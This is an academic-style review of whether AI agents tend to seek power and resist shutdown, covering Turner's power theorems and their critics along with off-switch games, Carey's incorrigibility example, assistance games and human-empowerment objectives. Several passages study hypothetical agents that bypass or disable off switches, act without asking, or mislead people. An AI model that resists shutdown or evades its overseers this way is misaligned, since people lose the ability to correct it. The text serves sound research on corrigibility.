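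This is an objection to the argument, not the definition, which correctly gives the armless robot less power. Measuring over many goals also gives it less power, because an agent without resources or access can achieve few of them. Dahl called such resources the base of power and distinguished them from the amount of power. A president's base includes the veto and the jobs he can hand out, but he has to use them to change what a senator does.

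People's power over other species also has a base. A lone, unarmed person is no match for a tiger, and people control tigers with fences, guns and organisations that took many generations to develop. Intelligence made these possible, but people also needed time and the freedom to act. Bales's case for taking powerful AI seriously therefore involves more than intelligence. He supposes that there will be many AI systems, that people will build them into military and economic systems, and that the AI systems will then seek more power. People control the first two conditions, at least initially. The third depends on whether power is useful for the AI systems' objectives.

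## Whether most objectives make power worth seeking, 2008 to 2026

Omohundro's chess robot has the same reason to stay on as Russell's coffee-fetching machine, since it can't play chess when it is switched off. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in 2008, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would have reasons like this. It would try to protect itself, keep its goals from changing, improve itself and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they would be "present unless explicitly counteracted".

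In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a more careful form, which became known as the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve a further goal. Some instrumental goals are convergent, which means they help, in Bostrom's words, "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The philosopher Christian Tarsney suggests in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many or all of the usual examples are forms of power, since survival, resources and information all make an agent better able to achieve whatever it wants.

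The thesis that most objectives make power worth seeking matters most when nobody knows what a machine's objective will be. When the objective is known, as with the chess robot, anyone can work out directly whether staying switched on would serve it.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2021, turned part of the thesis into a theorem. Their measure of power is the average over goals that Turner also used in his thesis. Its exact form is

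POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

- V*(s, R) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from situation s if it acts as well as possible under reward function R.
- R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already in s and can't change that.
- The fraction in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

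Suppose a robot can either press a button that switches it off for good or go through a gate into a hall with three rooms. The gate locks behind it, and it can stay in whichever room it picks. Its reward depends only on which of four outcomes it ends up in: off, room A, room B or room C. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently from between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

If the robot presses the button, it gets one draw, which averages 1/2. If it goes through the gate, it can pick the best of three draws. The chance that all three are below some number x is x³, so the highest averages 3/4. The robot therefore has more power in the hall than when it is off.

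Going through the gate is also the better choice in three quarters of draws, because being off has the highest of the four rewards in only a quarter of them.

### The counting argument

The theorem doesn't depend on uniform draws. Any four different rewards, such as 0, 3, 5 and 10, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The robot gets the highest reward for being off in 6 of these, and for one of the rooms in the other 18. In the theorem, "most" compares how many rearrangements of a reward function favour each action.

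To apply this to more complicated environments, Turner and colleagues need a symmetry, meaning a way of swapping situations that turns everything the agent could do after the first action into something it could do after the second. In the example, swapping "off" with "room A" is enough. If a reward function makes the button best, then after the swap room A has the highest reward, so the gate is best. Each reward function that favors the button is therefore matched by a different one that favors the gate, so at least as many favor the gate as the button. The 2021 theorem proves only this, and the three-to-one majority comes from counting in this particular example.

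Real environments rarely have symmetries exact enough to meet this condition for agents that discount the future. It is much easier to meet for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, because only the situations it could end up in have to match. In *Pac-Man*, a player who walks into a nearby ghost reaches a single "game over" screen, while one who turns away can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most reward functions, though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

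Keeping options open can be harmless. By the same reasoning, a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because it can do things with an intact vase that it can't do with a broken one.

The phrase "seeking power" also suggests more acquisition than the theorem supports. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two situations in one step in either direction, the agent's power in one differs from its power in the other by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, the difference is at most 0.01. By this measure, a patient robot gains almost no power by picking up a tool that it can pick up or put down in one step. Large changes in power come from events it can't easily reverse, such as being switched off.

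### When the count comes out the other way

Now suppose the robot's designers want it to press the button, and they manage to give "off" a reward between 0.9 and 1. The rooms still have rewards between 0 and 1. Being off is worth 0.95 on average, compared with 0.75 for the hall, and it is the best outcome in about 86% of draws.

This is consistent with the theorem. The high reward could go to any of the four outcomes, and the gate is better in three of those four versions. But the theorem counts all four equally, while the designers chose one on purpose. When Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, gave a talk about the measure, a listener named habryka objected that power appears only under a particular way of sampling goals, and that goals favouring being unable to do anything would make an agent shut itself off. Turner replied that with a finite number of situations, one can start by treating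 them all alike. That is sensible for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals, but a machine's builders know something about what they were aiming for.

The agent's best action may also differ from the one that gives it the most power. Suppose one path leads to a hall with rooms A, B and C, and a shorter one leads to a corridor with only A and B. The hall has a power of 3/4 and the corridor 2/3. But in two thirds of draws the best room is A or B, so the agent should take the shorter path. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same numbers to show that "optimal policies seek power" is not true by definition.

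### Other people as part of the environment

Unlike Russell's definition, Turner's measure covers objectives the agent doesn't have, and it doesn't require the agent to succeed regardless of what others do. Turner's model treats people's reactions only as part of the probabilities of what will happen after each action. If people nearly always leave a door open, a robot has nearly as much power in Turner's sense as if they couldn't shut it, even though its guaranteed value from a route through that door is zero because they could.

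An agent can therefore gain this kind of power without reducing anyone else's. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, agents that seek it tend to disempower others. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with a discount factor close to 1 will accumulate resources at others' expense.

Tarsney shows with an example that several agents can be extremely powerful at once. Some friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each can bring about any order with certainty, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Under a strict reading of Russell's "regardless", none of them has any power, because the others could refuse. The two views differ less once the friends want different things and stop deferring. One person can then be sure of getting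 anchovies only if the others can't prevent it, so power becomes at least partly competitive. Tarsney leaves open the exact conditions under which agents have reason to disempower each other.

### Agents that are not optimal

In the same talk, Turner imagined someone facing a dozen soldiers about to shoot. Some strange series of twitches might incapacitate anyone who saw it, and an optimal policy would begin with those twitches. This person would then have a lot of power as measured by average optimal value, which is absurd, because nobody could find the right twitches in time.

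Turner and colleagues therefore also define power relative to the policies that an agent can find. One of their environments has five final outcomes, two of which an agent exploring at random would almost certainly never reach. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it learns how to reach the three easy outcomes, and to 5/6 if it learns how to reach all five. The agent gains this power by learning, without acquiring anything. This makes Russell's claim that intelligence brings power precise, but it also shows that the gain stops once the agent has found every option available in its environment.

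*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It covers any procedure whose choices depend on adjustable settings, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a combination of settings makes it choose the first set, rearranging those settings makes it choose the second. If there are always n such rearrangements, and they never produce the same combination twice, then at least n times as many combinations lead to the second set as to the first.

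This covers agents that maximise utility and also some very crude ones. For example, a procedure might take a number from 1 to 6, then steer Pac-Man into the ghost if the number is 1 and towards fruit otherwise. A procedure that always picks the ghost is not covered, because no setting changes its choice.

The result depends on what the settings control. Suppose a character in a game has five actions, and four of them kill it. Under most settings, a procedure that attaches rewards to actions will choose a fatal one, because most of the actions are fatal, but a procedure that attaches rewards to outcomes will keep the character alive, because staying alive leads to more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider procedures that reward outcomes more useful in practice, and more worrying.

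The main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game in which DeepMind's Atari agent scored zero. That agent never left the first room, so no reward for objects in other rooms could affect what it learned. A different learning algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms. There is a key in the first room and a sword further on. If the algorithm produces an agent that stays with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values will produce an agent that leaves to get the sword.

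Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods are more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach many different tasks. This is plausible, and the game illustrates it well. They then predict that sufficiently advanced training will, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power in the real world. They present the link between retargetability and real-world power-seeking as speculation, since it requires that different rewards give agents different internal goals. They note that a reward changes an agent during training but doesn't necessarily become the agent's goal.

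### Goals that come from training

Training doesn't select goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the counting argument still works when the goal has to fit the agent's behaviour in training. They call a reward function training-compatible if that behaviour was optimal for it.

One example is *CoinRun*, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

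Suppose the agent is in a new situation, from which it can't return to anything it encountered in training, and must either shut down or carry on. Its training put no limits on the rewards of places it never visited, so swapping any of those rewards still gives a training-compatible goal. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a place the agent can visit repeatedly gives a goal that favours carrying on. If there are n such places, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour carrying on. That is 75% with 3 places and 99% with 99 places.

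The agent must also care enough about the future for the repeated visits to outweigh one immediate reward. This requires a γ above about 0.62 for a room that the agent can reach on its third move and never has to leave.

The proof is sound, but its assumptions favour the conclusion. In this model the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, and no reward is negative. If the agent instead lost a point at every step it kept running, and only one point in total for shutting down, it would do best to shut down immediately.

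Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any training-compatible goal. *CoinRun* gives some reason to doubt this. Its agent carried over a simple pattern from training, running to the end, instead of acquiring arbitrary preferences about unfamiliar places. A goal like that might still give it a reason to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is off can't run anywhere, but Omohundro's argument about the chess robot already explains this without counting goals. Krakovna and Kramar list both assumptions among those that need further investigation.

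### Why power gives only a partial ordering

The theorems so far mostly concern agents with a reward for each situation or observation. Tarsney assumes less, namely that the agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes and that its utilities come from a random process. This process treats all outcomes alike, rules out no set of preferences and never makes every outcome equally good.

If one position offers everything a second does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also lets the agent improve on every lottery the second offers, whatever its preferences are, the agent is certain to choose the first. It will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

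This supports some of the informal claims. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it hadn't survived, so survival only adds options. Free information doesn't remove options either, because the agent can ignore it. I. J. Good, who had predicted the intelligence explosion, published a closely related theorem about the value of information in 1966.

Most real choices add some options and remove others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions can predict which of two a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, with good ones worth 1 and bad ones 0. In the first position, an agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each.

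| Agent's preferences | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good, one is bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is good, three are bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one disaster, so it chooses the first position, while an agent that is hard to please chooses the second. Both positions give an agent some power, but predicting which one it will choose requires knowing something about its goals.

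Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can't do better anywhere else. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, but whether an agent should risk trying to get it depends on what it would have otherwise. Suppose the agent's best outcome is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. If its prospects without the attempt are worth 0.5, it should try when its chance of success is above 50%, but if they are worth 0.95, the chance must be above 95%.

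Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence would be a good guide to the behavior of AI systems with a realistic chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little about systems in a world like today's, where no one has such power and seeking power has serious downsides. The prediction therefore depends on how far one system can get ahead of everyone else, which the theorem doesn't cover.

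The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a narrower conclusion in *Instrumental Convergence?*. He finds that even agents with randomly selected desires would tend to leave less to chance, preserve those desires and keep more choices open for later. He finds no such tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Tarsney thinks his own results give resource acquisition some support, but concedes that assuming money or computing power helps with every possible goal is a considerable idealisation.

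### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the proofs but denies that they show what people who worry about AI need them to show. He separates three claims that the informal thesis runs together:

- Goal Realization: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
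- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Far fewer people rob banks than want money, and fewer still try to rule the world. The theorems support the claim that power is useful for many goals. They also support the claim that agents will seek power, but only for agents whose goals are random in the required sense. None of them proves that agents will go as far as trying to rule the world.

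Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown but only conjecture that agents will take resources from others. He considers shutdown avoidance a later step in the argument, used to explain why people couldn't stop a machine that was already trying to disempower them. This is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but it has less force against Russell, who needs to show that people couldn't switch off a machine with a harmful objective, not that the machine sought control from the start.

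Thorstad also asks what happens if designers replace the single "off" situation with a large network of harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely inside it but can't leave. In the hall example, this would be like having the button lead to four sleeping rooms instead of one. The best of four uniform draws averages 4/5, which is more than the 3/4 available in the hall, and the best of the seven rooms is a sleeping room in 4/7 of cases. By Turner's reasoning, most agents should now press the button.

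If this worked, the danger would be easy to fix. If it doesn't, the likely reason is that a capable agent would see no important difference between the sleeping rooms. But then the number of situations an action leads to was never a good guide to what an agent will do. Defenders of the theorem could reasonably reply that we should count only outcomes that differ in ways the agent might care about, and that the outside world has far more of those than Dreamland. But this reply relies on an assumption about what real agents care about, which is not part of the mathematics.

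Thorstad's most important objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he was never likely to have the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They write that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

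The objection is a strong reason not to treat n/(n + 1) as the probability that a real system will resist shutdown, but it doesn't show that the probability is low. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to learn enough about morality to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. But a system can know what people consider right without caring about it, just as a fraudster can know the law. Whether training makes AI systems care is an empirical question, and the best evidence so far comes from language models.

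Thorstad and Tarsney also apply different standards. Thorstad asks whether a wide range of agents would be likely to seek catastrophic amounts of power, and thinks the level of concern in current policy debates requires a correspondingly strong argument. Tarsney says a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. To estimate that chance, researchers would need to know which goals training tends to produce, how likely an attempt to gain power would be to succeed, and what the machine would lose if it failed.

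## Replacing the fixed objective, 2016 to 2026

Designers could worry less about which goals make machines seek power if they had an objective that gave machines a reason to accept correction. Two groups have each proposed such an objective. Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley want machines to pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, want machines to increase people's power to achieve whatever they might want. Neither proposal ensures that a trained system will adopt the objective its designers write down.

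### Assistance games

In *Human Compatible*, Russell sets out three principles for designing AI. The machines' only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. They start out uncertain what those preferences are. They ultimately learn about them from human behaviour, including speech and past choices as well as commands.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already given this idea a mathematical form, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, and at each step both receive the same reward:

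R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the situation, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. The letter θ (theta) stands for the person's preferences, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

The robot doesn't adopt the person's desires. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the robot as having "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". It therefore keeps a fixed objective, as in the standard model, but what it counts as success can change while it is running.

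In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51, but the robot knows only that the two values add up to 1. Someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that assumed the person was choosing this way would conclude that staples are probably worth much more than paperclips, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot can infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of each, worth 50. Because they share a reward, the person has a reason to show the robot what they value, and the robot has a reason to interpret the person's choice as teaching.

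### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about preferences matters only if the machine can learn more about them, as with the robot that had to bring coffee or tea. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) observed in *The Off-Switch Game* that an off switch lets the machine do this, because a person who presses the switch reveals something about what they want.

In their game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as a game in which chance first picks the value of the action and only the person sees that value.

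Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −10.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the person blocks the action whenever it is bad.

The robot gains 3 by waiting. It wants what is best for the person, and the person's decision contains information about that, so it has a reason to wait that has nothing to do with obedience. If the switch were connected to a device that cut the power at random 30% of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, and the robot should bypass the switch.

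People do make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

This is more than 4 only if e is below 0.3. With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
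|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The bottom row shows the standard model. A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting and loses something if the person ever errs. The middle row is less favorable to Russell's proposal, because a robot that learns well will become more confident and have less reason to wait. That is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

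Designers could keep the robot willing to wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but a robot that has no information about what people want can't work out which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from.

They also note that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot could disable the switch, study the person's situation and learn for certain whether the action is good, that would be worth 7, compared with 6 for waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time. The result therefore supports leaving the switch alone only while the person is the best available source of information about what they want.

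### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

The theorem also assumes that the robot starts with reasonable beliefs. If the robot is 99.9% sure that an action is good and thinks the person errs 5% of the time, it will still be about 98% sure after the person presses the switch, and it will attribute the press to a mistake.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which no order can help. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has turned a minus sign into a plus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The person's orders can only help it decide which of those two values is right, and both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action even when told to shut down. In 5% of all cases the person loses 50 as a result, which outweighs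 everything the robots could gain in the other 95%.

One remedy is to hard-code the robot to shut down when told, so that the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. This fails if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes the sound robots shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received works only if avoiding the switch would reduce its reward, however slightly. If the robot could gain slightly by using the switch's parts for something else, it would do that.

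Carey's objection is strong because people need an off switch most when everything else has failed, including the robot's model of their preferences. A designer could reply that the robot should allow for such errors by giving some probability to every preference a person might have. Carey answers that no computer could reason about all of them. A hard-coded switch at least requires only one small component to work. Russell's proposal doesn't rule out adding one, though Carey's examples show that it wouldn't be enough for a machine that could get around it.

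The off-switch game also falls short of what many researchers want, because an assistance-game robot shuts down only if it judges that doing so is best for the person. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the problem, which calls for agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The paper drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent about to do something catastrophic might rightly encourage people to shut it down.

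### When each side knows something the other doesn't

*Human Control* (2023) includes a proof that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the robot and the person each have private information.

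In the main example, an assistant has code that will delete files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
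| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. Running it is worth −1 on average with version 1.0 and 2 with version 2.0, so the person allows it only with 2.0, and the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Although the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing, the assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

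If one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make the decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In an invented example, the person has an old computer or one of two new models, A and B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| | Old | New, model A | New, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy code | −2 | 3 | 3 |
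| Modern code | −2 | 6 | −5 |

At first the person knows only whether the computer is old or new. If the assistant always asks, the person allows the code on new computers, and the six cases add up to 3 + 3 + 6 − 5 = 7. Running legacy code without asking would reduce the total to 5. If the person learns which model they have and the assistant still always asks, they should allow the code only on model A, for a total of 9. But if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, the person can infer from a question that the code is modern. They can then allow it on model A and block it on model B, for a total of 4 + 6 = 10. The better-informed person gets fewer questions because each question is more useful.

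In both examples the assistant could solve the problem by describing the code to the person, who could then make every decision correctly. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever one side can communicate everything it has observed, but that limited communication can again make the assistant ask less. A machine may not be able to explain everything if it knows far more than its user can follow. Their model also assumes that asking doesn't reduce the payoff. In the original off-switch example, the robot gains 3 by waiting, so it should act at once if interrupting the person would reduce the payoff by more than 3.

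### Several people and changing preferences

The basic assistance game has one person, whose preferences never change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left groups of people with competing objectives to future work.

When a robot serves more than one person, someone pressing the switch no longer shows that the action is bad overall. Suppose an action is worth 10 to one member of a household and −6 to another, and only the second can reach the switch. A robot that adds their preferences together values the action at 4 and can predict that the second person will block it, so it has a reason to bypass the switch. A robot that served only the second person would wait, but it would ignore the first person's preferences. Russell has discussed machines that give everyone's preferences equal weight, but this requires comparing different people's utilities, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem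 doesn't provide a way to do that.

Changing preferences raise a similar difficulty. If someone would hate a new routine today but like it after a month, the robot needs a rule for which preference counts, and θ doesn't include that rule. Behaviour is also an ambiguous guide to preferences. A person who presses the switch may dislike the action, or may like it and have made a mistake. The robot needs some prior information about how people err to tell these explanations apart.

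### AssistanceZero

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the robot has to plan its own actions while considering every preference the person might have. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues made the calculation exponentially faster in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by using the fact that the person already knows θ. Even so, most work used around ten possible goals or fewer.

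Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger game in an environment based on the block-building video game Minecraft. A person has to build a particular house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

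PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which block the person wants at each location and what the person will do next. The assistant then uses these estimates to look ahead through possible sequences of actions, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. If it estimates that a block has a 60% chance of being right, placing it is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. At 40%, placing it is worth −0.2 points, so the assistant should wait and perhaps watch a little longer.

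To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated person. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and combined imitation of those recordings with planning. They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, which is similar to an early stage in training a chatbot. These are the results with the simulated person, on houses that were not in the training set:

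| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero could also learn from corrections. When it had built some walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

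This is good evidence that assistance games can be solved at a useful scale. It is weaker evidence about controlling powerful machines, since the assistant had no off switch to protect or disable. The researchers could also specify exactly what a finished house was worth, which nobody can do for human preferences in general. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because it was hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft. They suggest treating chat messages as actions in an assistance game, so that a language model would have an incentive to ask clarifying questions, but they didn't test this.

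### Empowerment

A machine could avoid guessing what people want if it simply helped them keep their options open. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a general measure of control to replace utility functions that designers have to adjust for each new case. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can send to its own later observations:

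empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is an action or sequence of actions by the agent, and S′ is what the agent observes afterwards. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the number of bits someone could learn about A by seeing S′. The formula uses the probability distribution over actions, p(a), that makes this number largest.

Someone with four buttons that reliably open four different doors has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the buttons open the same door, only three results are possible and empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. If the doors open at random whichever button is pressed, empowerment is zero. A switch that should turn a light on or off but does the opposite 10% of the time gives 0.53 bits instead of 1. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, explains that the measure concerns the influence an agent could have, whether or not the agent uses it.

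The formula for empowerment contains no goals, so it counts influence that nobody wants. A control panel that can show 1,000 different screen patterns gives its user about 10 bits, while a button that either opens the only exit or leaves it shut gives 1 bit. A machine maximising empowerment would give someone who needs to get out the panel instead of the button. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this kind of error can be arbitrarily large. The paper also considers an interface rewired so that every attempt to reach a goal leads to the wrong result, like a lift in which every button is labelled with the wrong floor. The passengers' choices still determine where the lift goes, so the amount of information is unchanged, but passengers who trust the labels never reach the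 floor they want.

### Measuring the power to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put goals back into the measure without asking which one a person has. Their August 2026 successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives most of the formulas from axioms. The calculation starts with C(g), the probability that a person would reach goal g if they tried, reduced if it would take a long time. The machine estimates this from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. It then combines the results for all the goals the person might have:

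individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Suppose someone can be sure of reaching any one of k goals and has no chance of reaching the others. Each of the k goals contributes 1 to the sum, so the person's power is log₂ k. Two such goals give 1 bit, and each doubling of k adds another.

The exponent ζ (zeta) makes reliable options count for more. With the suggested value of 2, four goals that each have a 50% chance of success contribute 4 × 0.5² = 1, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits, whereas two certain goals give log₂ 2 = 1 bit. This follows from an axiom that power increases when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Other axioms require that goals a person can't reach make no difference, and that power over two independent parts of life adds up.

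The next step combines people:

group power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power)

The axioms require some aversion to inequality, and designers choose how much by setting the number ξ (xi). A higher ξ gives more weight to the people with the least power. Take two people with 1 bit each and let ξ = 1. Their group power is −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If one of them loses their last choice and drops to 0 bits, their term in the sum rises to 1, so the group's power is below 0 however much the other person gains. In a group of three who start with 1 bit each, large enough gains for the other two could outweigh the loss. To protect someone's last choice against gains by 1,000 others, ξ has to be about 10.

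Finally, the machine combines the group's power over time and across possible futures, giving extra weight to the worst periods and outcomes. It favours high-scoring actions but does not always choose the highest-scoring one, because Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power.

### How such a machine would behave

Because the measure allows for human error, the machine wouldn't offer people endless options. For example, a person choosing from a menu might be 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any one of the others.

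| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the one they want | Individual power (ζ = 2) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits | 6.6 bits |

A machine maximising empowerment would prefer the longest menu, but one maximising human power would offer 19 items.

The machine would also ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, obeying immediately gives a discounted chance of success of 0.891. Asking for one confirmation raises this to 0.964, and asking for a second lowers it to 0.958, so the machine should ask once.

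In the 2025 version, the machine assumes that people prepare for the worst thing it hasn't publicly ruled out, much like the assumption behind guaranteed value. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption because it gives the machine a reason to make binding commitments, such as promising to respond to a command in a particular way, not because it is realistic. In their small experiment, a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. A robot that knew nothing about the goal learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way in all five training runs. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but the experiment tested only a tiny world with one person.

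The predictions about shutdown are more worrying. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* predicts that, in a simplified case, the machine would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It might also disable the pause button if people would press it often or would lose a lot of power without the machine's help, so a more useful machine has a stronger reason to keep running.

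In the off-switch game, pressing the switch is evidence that the robot has misjudged what the person wants. Here it isn't, because the machine doesn't estimate what the person wants, and stopping the machine is just one more goal that a person might have. The objective is therefore fixed in the full sense of the standard model. If its designers have left out something important about power, the machine can't learn this from people's objections. Heitzig and Potham accept that the machine might mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs would help them reach their goals, and that it might gain power faster than people do. They call for independent researchers to try to break the approach.

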